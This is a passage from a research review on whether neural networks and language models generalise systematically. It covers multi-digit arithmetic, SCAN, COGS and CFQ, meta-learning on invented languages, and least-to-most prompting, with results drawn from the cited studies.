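A network with Abacus embeddings can still tell which number comes first, which matters for subtraction. McLeish and colleagues trained networks on an even mix of addition and subtraction, and the networks could do both with longer numbers than they had trained on. The gain was smaller for multiplication, where networks were nearly perfect up to the 15 digits they had trained on, but not beyond. This is probably because multiplication requires combining digits whose Abacus positions do not match. For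 example, the tens column of 47 × 36 combines the units digit of each number with the tens digit of the other.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) takes built-in alignment much further. It argues that multiplication seems to require links between distant digits only because people write numbers in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' findings, which concern transformers that read the digits in a line. But the grid already specifies which digits to combine. The network's success shows that the remaining steps are simple, but it is little evidence about whether a learner could discover the grid from examples.

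### Training on a model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to add 100-digit numbers without position encoding. A transformer can still tell the order of tokens to some extent, because each token receives information only from those before it. They first trained a network with 14 million weights on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. In each further round, the network answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, and they added these answers to the training data without checking them. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

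This works only if the network can already handle slightly longer numbers than it has seen, because its own answers contain no outside information about what is correct. When sums were written with the leading digit first, errors accumulated and the process broke down. Wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a network trained on sums of up to ten digits stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits.

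The network needed more help with multiplication. It was given correct solutions for numbers of up to five digits, and it wrote out each row and the running total. Without filtering, it solved only 13.7% of problems with two six-digit numbers after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five networks from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them produced it. On problems with a five-digit and a six-digit number, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers kept were correct, because different networks seldom make the same mistake. With both filters, accuracy at round 31 was nearly perfect for pairs of numbers with up to nine digits each.

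Agreement provides the correction that the formula qⁿ leaves out. Lee and colleagues never gave the network the right answers to longer problems, but they did supply a schedule of gradually harder problems and a way to discard bad answers. The first network could multiply numbers only slightly longer than those in training, so it had not learned multiplication as a rule for numbers of every length. The rounds extended its procedure to longer numbers.

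### Which number comes first

In the format that Lee and colleagues used, long multiplication has one row for each digit of the second number, so swapping two numbers of different lengths changes the number of rows. For example, 34,895 × 148 has three rows and 148 × 34,895 has five, though both contain 15 digit products. A model that often left out rows might therefore do worse in the second order even if it could compute every digit product correctly.

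Lee and colleagues trained on both orders, and McLeish and colleagues tested addition with every combination of lengths up to 100 digits, but neither team compared the two orders directly. The best evidence that order matters when the numbers differ in length is still the study of gemma-2-2b described earlier, in which addition accuracy depended on whether the longer number came first.

### Recent models without a calculator

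Language models have improved a good deal since GPT-4's 59%. Most models tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones unless they write out their reasoning. This drop is more likely to come from having to fit the whole calculation into a fixed number of layers than from compounding errors alone. Written steps let a model reuse those layers for each part of the calculation. Compounding errors alone would not cause such a sharp drop, because a model that gets 90% right with nine digit products would still get about 75% right with 25 at the same error rate per product.

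*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% for numbers of up to eight digits, that smaller models collapsed at four digits, and that all of them failed at 15. The frontier models presumably wrote out their working, since eight digits are too many for a direct answer. They almost certainly did not use a calculator, as some commercial models do, because it would have handled 15 digits too. The formula fits fairly well here, since a model that solved half of the eight-digit problems would solve about 9% of the 15-digit ones with the same error rate per digit product. *Beyond Accuracy* likewise attributes the difference between multiplication and addition to the number of partial products, which grows with the square of the length.

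Two other results suggest that accuracy depends on the amount of calculation as well as the length of the numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) multiplies the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits and finds that the result strongly predicts accuracy. This measure is 36 for 417 × 316 but only 24 for 407 × 306, which has fewer non-zero digit products. *Close enough?* (2026) finds that Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, becomes less accurate as carries increase. We would expect both patterns from a model that follows the school method but makes slips. They would also fit Deng and colleagues' shortcuts, because zeros and missing carries reduce the number of input digits that affect each digit of the answer.

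## Known words in new combinations: SCAN and later tests

Someone who learns a new verb can immediately follow instructions that combine it with "twice" or "left", much as a pupil who knows the single-digit products can multiply numbers of any length. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a small invented language called SCAN to test whether neural networks can do the same.

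### A language of 20,910 commands

SCAN pairs simple English commands with sequences of actions. A network given "jump left" should output LTURN JUMP, a left turn followed by a jump. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone or take one of six directions ("left", "right", "opposite left", "opposite right", "around left", "around right"). "Turn" always takes a direction. This gives 34 phrases. Each can also end in "twice" or "thrice", which brings the total to 102. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after", which gives 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

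Each word has a fixed effect. "Jump opposite left after walk twice" works out as follows:

1. "After" reverses the order, so "walk twice" comes first.
2. "Twice" repeats the action, which gives WALK WALK.
3. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the action, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.

The answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Around left" repeats the verb's action four times with a left turn before each, so "jump around left" takes eight actions and "jump around left thrice" takes 24.

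### Four ways to divide the commands

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations on each of four splits and counted an answer as correct only if every action was right.

The table compares the best networks with an imaginary learner called the phrase-joiner, which memorises the meaning of every phrase in its training data. It can correctly order two phrases joined by "and" or "after", but it can't apply "twice" or "left" to anything new. Its scores can be calculated from the grammar.

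| Split | Missing from training | Phrase-joiner | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of the commands | 100% | 99.8% |
| Length | all commands that take 24 or more actions | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | all longer commands with "turn left" | 32.9% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | all longer commands with "jump" | 4.2% | 1.2% |

The random split therefore can't show whether a network has learned what "twice" means. Lake and Baroni got about 93% accuracy when they trained on only 4% of the commands, and about 54% when they trained on 2%. But even at 2%, every phrase in the test also occurred in training, eight times on average.

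On the length split, the networks' successes resemble the phrase-joiner's. Of the 3,920 test commands, 3,144 contain a phrase like "jump around left thrice", which is too long to occur in training. The phrase-joiner can answer only the other 776, all of which have eight or nine words. The network that did best across all four splits also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. Its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions, and 26 is the first length at which every command contains a phrase missing from training.

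The best network on this split scored 20.8%. When Lake and Baroni prevented it from stopping before it had produced the right number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, three times that of the phrase-joiner. The network had partly learned to repeat actions but tended to stop at a familiar length.

### Why "jump" fails and "turn left" mostly succeeds

In the "jump" split, the training data include the command "jump" on its own and every command that doesn't contain the word. They include "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but not "jump twice". The "turn left" split works the same way, yet the best network solved 90.3% of the held-out commands.

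Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the actions the networks had to produce. The action LTURN appears throughout the training data, because "walk left" also requires it, so a network learns to produce LTURN before, after and between other actions. JUMP appears only as the complete answer to "jump". In every other training example, the correct next action is a different one, so training keeps lowering the score of JUMP everywhere except in that answer. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) likewise attributes the failure to biases in the training data.

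The hidden states fit this explanation. The state for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the state for "look" and 0.65 to the state for "walk", where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. The closest state to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them didn't carry over to "jump".

The successful results on "turn left" also included odd errors. In a typical run, one network made 45 errors, all involving a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" joined to another phrase. It solved "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which a learner that had the rule would find easier.

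### Whether "jump" was a fair test

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, object that nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is a verb. Lake and Baroni concede that their network may have lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, though they suspect people would still use the word correctly in new combinations.

The objection is strong for "jump left". Like "jump", "turn left" is a complete command, but it can't take another "left", so a learner can't be sure that "jump" can take a direction. The objection is much weaker for "jump twice". The training data contain 27 other phrases that can take "twice", from "walk" to "turn around right", and "twice" repeats all of them. "And" and "after" are just as regular. Of the 7,706 held-out commands, 992 use "jump" only with "twice", "thrice", "and" or "after", yet in a typical run,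 one of Lake and Baroni's networks solved only two commands in the entire test.

Lake and Baroni also added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With eight of them the network solved 38.3% of the rest, with 16 it solved 77.8%, and with 32 it solved 88.4%. They conclude that a lack of evidence was not the only problem, because a learner with rules would not improve so gradually. But the numbers depend on the training method. Bastings and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of examples peaked, and one of their networks reached 58.2% with a single added command and 88.0% with eight, though a person would probably need none.

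*Compositionality decomposed* describes a follow-up that avoids the objection. The networks had to interpret "jump around right" after training on "jump", "around" and "right" in other combinations. The results gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but the researchers still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

### New words in old structures, and new structures

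SCAN covers very little English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment and asked networks to translate each sentence into a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁),

which states that x₁ is a cat and that x₁ does the smiling in the event x₂. The numbers give the positions of the words, counted from zero.

COGS has 21 kinds of held-out sentence. In eighteen, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure for the first time. The other three require a new structure. The table gives examples of both, with results for a small transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

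| In training | In the test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A **hedgehog** ate the cake | The baby liked the **hedgehog** | 31% | 18% |
| Henry liked a **cockroach** | The **cockroach** ate the bat | 87% | 51% |
| The crocodile **blessed** William | A muffin was **blessed** | 99% | 48% |
| **Paula** (alone) | The child helped **Paula** | 0% | 0% |
| Noah ate **the cake on the plate** | **The cake on the table** burned | 0% | 0% |
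| Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | 0% | 0% |

On new sentences of the kinds that occurred in training, the networks scored 96 to 99%. On the held-out kinds, the transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads in both directions 16%. Among the held-out kinds, the transformer averaged 41% on those with new words in old structures and 0% on those with new structures.

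The hedgehog and cockroach sentences come closest to the rearrangements in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. A network with one meaning for "hedgehog", usable in any position, should do equally well whether the word moves from subject to object or from object to subject. The transformer succeeded far more often when an object became a subject.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the 18 easier cases as learning to fill fixed templates. More training examples help with this. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples for each held-out word from one to 100, the transformer's overall accuracy rose from 35% to 63%. The extra examples contain no new structures, so they could not help with those. In deeper nesting, 90.3% of the errors came from ending the formula too early, much as the SCAN networks stopped at familiar lengths.

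### Measuring how new a combination is

Kim and Linzen chose their gaps by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead calculated how much the combinations in a training set differ from those in a test. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, and the network must translate each into a database query.

The researchers generated the questions from rules, which they call atoms, and recorded how each question combined them. They call these combinations compounds. For example, someone might train a model on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and test it on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which use the same atoms in new compounds.

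If pₖ is the share of item k in training and qₖ its share in the test, the divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α).

D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the training and test sets have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 and kept D at or below 0.02, so that both sets contain the same parts in nearly the same proportions. For compounds, they set α to 0.1 and made D as large as possible.

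With the lower value of α, the divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs. Suppose there are only two compounds, which make up 10% and 90% of the test. If they make up 90% and 10% of training, the divergence is only 0.15. If the second compound is missing from training, the divergence is 0.87. With α at 0.5, the reversed shares would give 0.40.

A random split of CFQ has a compound divergence of zero, and the hardest splits reach about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues tested three types of network and found that accuracy fell sharply as divergence rose. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the same is true of networks designed for recombination.

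This is good evidence that unfamiliar combinations cause errors, but length contributes too. In the hardest splits, the training queries were about 16 to 27% shorter than the test queries. Kim and Linzen point out that a split chosen by this formula may not correspond to any linguistic principle. A low CFQ score shows that a network depends on familiar combinations but doesn't identify what it failed to learn, whereas COGS can show that it failed on modified subjects.

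### Several abilities, and exceptions to the rules

These tests measure several different abilities, and a network may have one without the others. *Compositionality decomposed* separates compositional generalisation into such abilities. Systematicity, which the "jump" split tests, is the ability to recombine known parts. Substitutivity concerns how replacing one part of an expression with another affects the expression's meaning. The SCAN length split tests a third ability, applying known rules more times than in training.

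*Compositionality decomposed* also examines overgeneralisation, the use of a rule where an exception applies, such as treating a turncoat as a kind of coat because a trench coat is one. In Kim and Linzen's example from grammar, English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "gave" allows both. COGS leaves such cases out, so it tests whether a network extends patterns but not whether it extends them too far.

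Natural language is a less straightforward test of rules than addition because, unlike addition, it has exceptions. For example, the usual meanings of the words in "kick the bucket" don't combine to give the idiom's meaning. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) describes a tension between local compositionality, in which a phrase gets its meaning from its immediate parts, and more global forms. It argues for tests on real text, where meanings combine less simply than numbers in a sum, and uses machine translation as its example.

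The hardest part of COGS has a similar problem. In the training data, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, point out that a learner could reasonably conclude that subjects don't allow them, because many languages treat subjects and objects differently. On this view, a model that scores zero on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" may have learned a different rule from the one the experimenters intended, like the child in the earlier example who continued 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111.

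### Random seeds, output formats and training choices

Results on these tests vary widely between runs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the training examples, so a single run shows little about what a type of network can learn. On the held-out COGS sentences, the standard deviation was six to eight percentage points, compared with at most one on ordinary test sentences. A transformer about five times as large averaged 20% on the held-out sentences, with a standard deviation of 26 points. One of Bastings and colleagues' networks averaged 59.1% on "turn left", with a standard deviation of 16.8 points.

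Training length also matters. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer for a fixed 300 passes through the COGS data, instead of stopping when accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off. It scored 81.3% overall, compared with Kim and Linzen's 35%. Nearly all of the gain came from the 18 cases that put new words in old structures, and a model that got only those cases right would score 86%.

Wu and colleagues then changed details of the formulas that do not affect their meaning. Each variable in COGS consists of an x, an underscore and a number. When they deleted the x and the underscore, the transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on names that had appeared only alone in training and were now used as objects. They suspect that the network had learned to write an x after nearly every comma, because that pair of symbols occurs 44,846 times in training, ten times as often as a comma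 followed by the most common name.

Joining existing training examples into longer ones also made deeper nesting much easier for the models. The joined examples had longer inputs and higher variable numbers, but no deeper nesting. Most of the earlier failure on nested clauses therefore came from length.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures on modified subjects to how the variables are numbered. In training, only objects had modifiers such as "on the plate", and objects come late in a sentence, so the network had seen these modifiers only with high numbers. Moving some objects to the front raised the transformer's accuracy from 0 to 18.6%. Accuracy reached 82.7% when they also added subjects with another kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", and used the same symbol for both kinds in the formula. But the network could also learn from these sentences that subjects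 can have modifiers, so the gain can't be due to numbering alone. In their revised test, which leaves these sentences out, LSTMs averaged 13.4% on modified subjects and transformers 4.5%.

High scores can also mislead. Bastings and colleagues noticed that a network can solve many SCAN commands by translating the words in order. They removed some networks' access to their own previous outputs, and these networks still scored 100% on the random split. On the reverse task, turning actions back into commands, the same kinds of network scored only 51 to 61%, while versions that kept this access scored 99.8%.

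### What a pretrained model has already seen

All the networks described so far learned only from the test's own training data. If a model is trained on web text, its training data may already include the held-out combinations, a problem Xu and colleagues call combination leakage. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, consider SCAN and COGS a poor fit for such models for this reason. SCAN's commands and answers have also been public for years, so a recent model's training data may include the test itself.

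COGS scores are hard to interpret for pretrained models such as T5, an older Google model trained on web text. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 97% on new words in old structures. Its pretraining text almost certainly included sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, so the score is weak evidence that T5 could work out this use from a single example. The text must also have included many sentences with modified subjects, yet T5 scored 0% on those, so familiarity with the English sentences was not enough for it to produce formulas of an unfamiliar shape.

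### Asking a model to write the rule

Xu and colleagues hold out no examples, which avoids the question of what counts as new. Their task turns a string of four letters into a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controls four cells and has two possible values, so there are 16 possible strings. The model is given all 16 strings with their grids and has to write a program that produces the grids.

The score depends on how compact the program is. A program that uses the rule links each of the eight letter values to its four cells, which takes 8 × 5 = 40 entries. A program that lists every example takes 16 × 20 = 320. Each wrong grid adds 20 to the total. Xu and colleagues convert the total to a scale from 0 (320 or more) to 100 (40). For example, a program with 80 entries and two wrong grids has a total of 120 and scores 71.

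The results below are for models released in 2024 and early 2025, averaged over 30 versions of each layout.

| Cells controlled by each letter | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row, in order | 95.7 | 92.9 | 0 |
| One 2 × 2 block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 0 |
| One column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0 |

The rule has the same form in all four layouts, and the examples fully determine it in each. A model that looked for what each letter controls should therefore do about equally well on all four. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on cells being next to each other in the text, as cells in the same row are. Even assigning the letters to the rows in random order lowered o3-mini's score to 73.2.

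A low score doesn't show that a model can't find the rule, though. With random cells, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no errors, and their programs were close to a list of the examples, which is a correct and easy solution for 16 examples. Lack of programming skill probably doesn't explain the low scores, since four models that were given the rule in words wrote a correct program at least 98% of the time.

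Xu and colleagues also gave some models eight of the examples and asked for the grids of other strings. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode got 86.7% of these right with blocks, although its programs for the same layout scored only 1.9. Copying the most similar example would always fail here, because changing one letter changes all four of its cells. The model could therefore recombine parts in cases where it did not write a compact rule. Its accuracy fell to 30% with random cells, so layout affected its answers as well as its programs.

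### Adjectives and nouns

Dhar and colleagues tested ordinary English phrases on 12 open models with two to 14 billion weights, from families released in 2023 and 2024. Their three tests correspond to abilities from *Compositionality decomposed*:

- For substitutivity, the model judges whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
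- For systematicity, it judges whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- For overgeneralisation, it has to tell cases like "trench coat" from cases like "turncoat".

Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions did not do consistently better, and some did much worse. On the first test, instruction tuning lowered the score of the smaller Llama 2 model from 78.0 to 18.0. All 12 models scored between 33.3 and 42.7 on systematicity.

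These scores may reflect the models' answering habits more than their grasp of adjectives. Five models scored exactly 33.33 on the systematicity test. On Dhar and colleagues' measure, a model that gave the same answer to every question would get this score if half the right answers were "yes". Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first test, which also suggests that they gave the same answer every time.

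The models' hidden states contained more information than their answers. For the first two tests, Dhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from these states, and it did better than chance throughout. They conclude that the models represent how adjectives and nouns combine but do not reliably use this information in their answers. They acknowledge not testing whether the models use it at all. The classifier might also have learned how individual adjectives behave instead of how they combine with nouns, since "alleged" blocks the inference with almost any noun. Testing it only on adjectives absent from its training data would help rule this out.

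## Teaching and prompting models to recombine

The networks that failed on "jump twice" had trained on one fixed language, in which "jump" always meant JUMP. They could fit their training data without having to infer a word's meaning from an example and use it in a new combination. Researchers have since trained networks to do this, shown language models how to break a command into parts, and built software that combines the parts for the models.

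### Made-up words and coloured discs

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, began by testing people. They invented a small language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured discs. Four of its words each mean one colour, and three others repeat or rearrange colours. The assignment of words varied between participants, but one version looked like this:

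| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | red, green, blue | dax → RED |
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | puts the second colour between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | reverses the order of what comes before and after it | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

The fourth colour word, "zup", appeared in the examples only on its own, as "jump" does in SCAN. The words can also combine, as in "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN because "kiki" moves the blue disc to the front.

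The 25 participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new questions. They got 80.7% right overall, and 72.5% of the questions whose answers were longer than any in the examples. Someone who knew that an answer had two discs and guessed at random would be right 2.8% of the time. These scores exclude five people who failed attention checks, and a further 13% of the data, from stages in which a participant had not mastered the examples after three attempts.

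People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, the participant gave one disc for each word, as if "fep" were another colour. In 23.3% of the mistakes on questions with "kiki", the participant put the discs in the same order as the words, so "dax kiki lug" would become RED BLUE.

### Training on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni trained a network by meta-learning, which means giving it many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each task, or episode, had its own random grammar with four colour words and three function words. The network received the examples and a question as one input. "Dax" could mean red in one episode and be a function word in the next, so the network could not store its meaning in the weights and had to infer it from the examples.

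Lake and Baroni trained the network, an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 episodes, then fixed its weights and tested it on the same questions as the human participants. They had kept the participants' grammar out of training, even in versions with other words or colours. In the best of ten runs, the network's most likely answer was right every time. The same architecture, trained in the usual way on the 14 examples alone, got every question wrong in all ten runs.

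Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make the same mistakes as people. In a fifth of the training questions, they replaced the right answer with one from a procedure that imitated human errors. Half the time this procedure translated word by word, and otherwise it sometimes swapped a function's two inputs. When they sampled answers from the trained network, 82.4% were right, close to the 80.7% for people. This match is unsurprising because a network that faithfully reproduced its training answers would be right slightly more than 80% of the time.

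The types of error matched less closely. Word-by-word translation made up 56.3% of the network's mistakes but 24.4% of people's. Questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten questions.

A symbolic program that had the grammar built in and made the same mixture of mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The experiment therefore can't show whether people learn as the network does or follow rules and sometimes make mistakes.

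### Practising "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni then applied the method to SCAN and to COGS, the test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. For SCAN, they built episodes from the existing training commands by shuffling the meanings of "walk", "run", "look", "jump", "left" and "right". For example, "walk" might mean LOOK in one episode. The words "twice" and "and" kept their meanings in every episode.

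| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, new words in old structures | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| SCAN, length | not reported | 0% |
| COGS, new structures | not reported | 0% |

In the "jump" split, the main obstacle is that JUMP occurs only as the complete answer to "jump". The shuffling removes this obstacle, because JUMP now also occurs wherever WALK or LOOK used to.

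Some held-out commands reappear by chance. Lake and Baroni shuffle the words and the actions separately, so about one shuffle in 36 turns "walk twice", WALK WALK, into "jump twice", JUMP JUMP. "Jump twice" has different answers in other episodes, so the network can't simply memorise this one and still has to look up "jump" in the examples. But the combination is no longer new to it.

On COGS, most of the improvement over earlier work came without meta-learning. Lake and Baroni's ordinary transformer, trained for 300 passes through the data, scored 93.9%, compared with 41% for Kim and Linzen's. Lake and Baroni also built some knowledge of grammar into the meta-learning. They shuffled common nouns only with other common nouns and verbs only with similar verbs, and they occasionally replaced a noun with a name. Those replacements gave the network direct practice for test sentences like "The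 child helped Paula", where a name seen only on its own in training takes a noun's place.

The scores of zero on the length split and on new structures show the limits of this practice. With the coloured discs, the network had handled answers longer than those in its examples, but those answers were within the eight-disc limit that applied throughout its training.

### Rules outside the practised range

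Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network trained only on right answers. They kept the participants' grammar and examples but generated 100 new questions, and tried each with every assignment of words and colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

The network had trouble with the question "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "dax" is red and "zup" is yellow, the answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red. The network got questions of this form right for 46% of the colour assignments, or 64% when the examples were shuffled. The colours should make no difference, yet with the examples in their original order, accuracy was 62% when "zup" was green and 16% when it was yellow.

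The original test contained nearly the same question, with "zup" in place of "dax", and the network answered it correctly. But all six discs in that answer have the same colour, so a network that put the parts in the wrong order would also have got it right. Goodale and Mascarenhas's version exposes such ordering errors. Some of the wrong answers fit another way of grouping the words, and counting these as correct would raise accuracy to 70% and 86%.

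They also changed how often "fep" repeats a colour. In training, function words had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, less reliably as the number rose, but it could not learn to produce the colour once or nine times. The failure at nine could be a problem with length. A stronger result comes from a new network they trained without any four-disc rules. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, though it had practised shorter and longer rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to fill this gap easily, which seems likely, but nobody has tested people on these questions.

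Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new Lake and Baroni's other test grammars were. Of the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni set aside to check the network, 179 had the same set of function rules as a training grammar, with different words and colours. A network could do well on these by recognising a familiar set of rules. This objection doesn't apply to the participants' grammar, which Lake and Baroni kept out of training in any renamed form.

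Woydt and colleagues also found that the network did badly on some grammars, with 41%, 52% and 54% accuracy on the worst three. On the worst, it confused the word meaning "twice" with the one meaning "thrice". The word for "twice" appeared in only one example, which also contained the word for "thrice", but a careful reader could have worked out its meaning. Because these were the three worst cases out of 200, they show that the network can fail within the range it was trained on, but not how often it does.

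### Whether practice answers Fodor and Pylyshyn

Lake and Baroni say they have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network without built-in symbols behaved as systematically as people. They accept that the network does not generalise in ways it has not practised. They say the method works when a new episode as a whole resembles the training episodes, even if the question differs from the examples within that episode.

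Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that even perfect behaviour would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain systematicity. Lake and Baroni write that the network's systematicity comes from its training data, not its architecture. The same architecture can therefore produce a network that does not recombine, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to connectionism.

According to Woydt and colleagues, a training method that reliably produces systematic networks would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single systematic network would not. Lake and Baroni's method comes closer to meeting that standard than ordinary training does, but it produces systematic behaviour only for the kinds of rules it covers.

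Practice might explain systematicity in people, since children also get better at learning and combining words. Lake and Baroni raise this possibility but say that training on many related grammars is not a realistic account of childhood. If practice does explain it, the ability would come in degrees and depend on experience, contrary to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that it belongs to the nature of minds. The experiment makes this explanation more credible but does not test it in people.

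### Learning from weights and from context

Lake and Baroni's network uses both what training has stored in its weights and the examples in its input. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result, in which a meta-trained network correctly handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, asked whether the source of information affects how a network generalises.

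Each item in their test has two features. The network learns the labels for three combinations of these features and then has to label the fourth.

| | X | W |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | star | star |
| **B** | ? | circle |

The first feature alone predicts the label, so a learner that uses this rule will answer "circle" for BX. A learner that compares whole items will be undecided, because BX shares one feature with AX, a star, and one with BW, a circle.

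Small transformers followed the rule when they had learned the three combinations through training. When the combinations appeared only in the input, the transformers chose each of the two labels about equally often. These transformers had first been trained to use examples in their input, but on tasks that either strategy could solve. When the training tasks required the rule instead, the transformers also followed it for combinations in the input.

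"Rule-based" means less here than in the rest of this report. Suppose that a learner gives each feature a score and adds the two scores, with +1 for a star and −1 for a circle. If it fits all three known combinations, its score for the fourth has to be

BX = BW + AX − AW = −1 + 1 − 1 = −1,

which is a circle. It will pass the test even if it gives some weight to the irrelevant feature.

The same calculation would give the block of sums missing from GPT-2's addition table. For example, 47 + 48 is (47 + 38) + (37 + 48) − (37 + 38), or 85 + 85 − 75 = 95. GPT-2 was trained on all three sums but still failed in the middle of the missing block. Training a model's weights therefore does not always teach it a rule, even when a simple combination of known answers would be enough.

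Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a language model of 70 billion weights. They put all the examples in the prompt, using words for colours and shapes as features and made-up words as labels. Since the model already preferred to sort items by colour, they compared its answers with a control in which both features predicted the label equally well. The model relied more on the predictive feature than it did in the control, so it partly followed the rule. A model with seven billion weights showed a smaller difference, and one with a billion showed almost none.

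Making the small transformers larger had no such effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, and that only larger models learn to use them. This fits the meta-learning results, where the training tasks determined what the network could do with new examples. But pretraining did not make language models fully systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 reached only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task.

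### Solving a command in steps

A user can also guide a language model without changing its weights. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used one prompt to have a model divide a SCAN command into shorter ones, and another to have it solve these in order. They added each answer to the prompt for the next command.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice":

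| Command | Answer |
|---|---|
| look right | RTURN LOOK |
| look around right | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 |
| look around right thrice | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3 |
| walk twice | WALK × 2 |
| the whole command | (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3, then WALK × 2 |

With this method, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 series, solved 99.7% of the SCAN length split. The first prompt contained eight examples of how to divide a command, and the second contained 14 worked translations. With the same 14 translations but no division into shorter commands, the model scored 16.2%. If the model had already seen SCAN's published answers, that would have helped both scores, so it is unlikely to explain the high one.

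The notation also makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to write a long answer. The full answer in the table has 26 actions, but the model writes only a short expression, which a separate program expands. Earlier networks often failed on this split because they stopped at a familiar length. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could also learn from a few examples to expand such expressions with 99.7% accuracy.

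### Who supplies the decomposition

In SCAN, the prompt gives the model most of the plan. Its eight examples show which phrase to solve first and how to build on it, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command.

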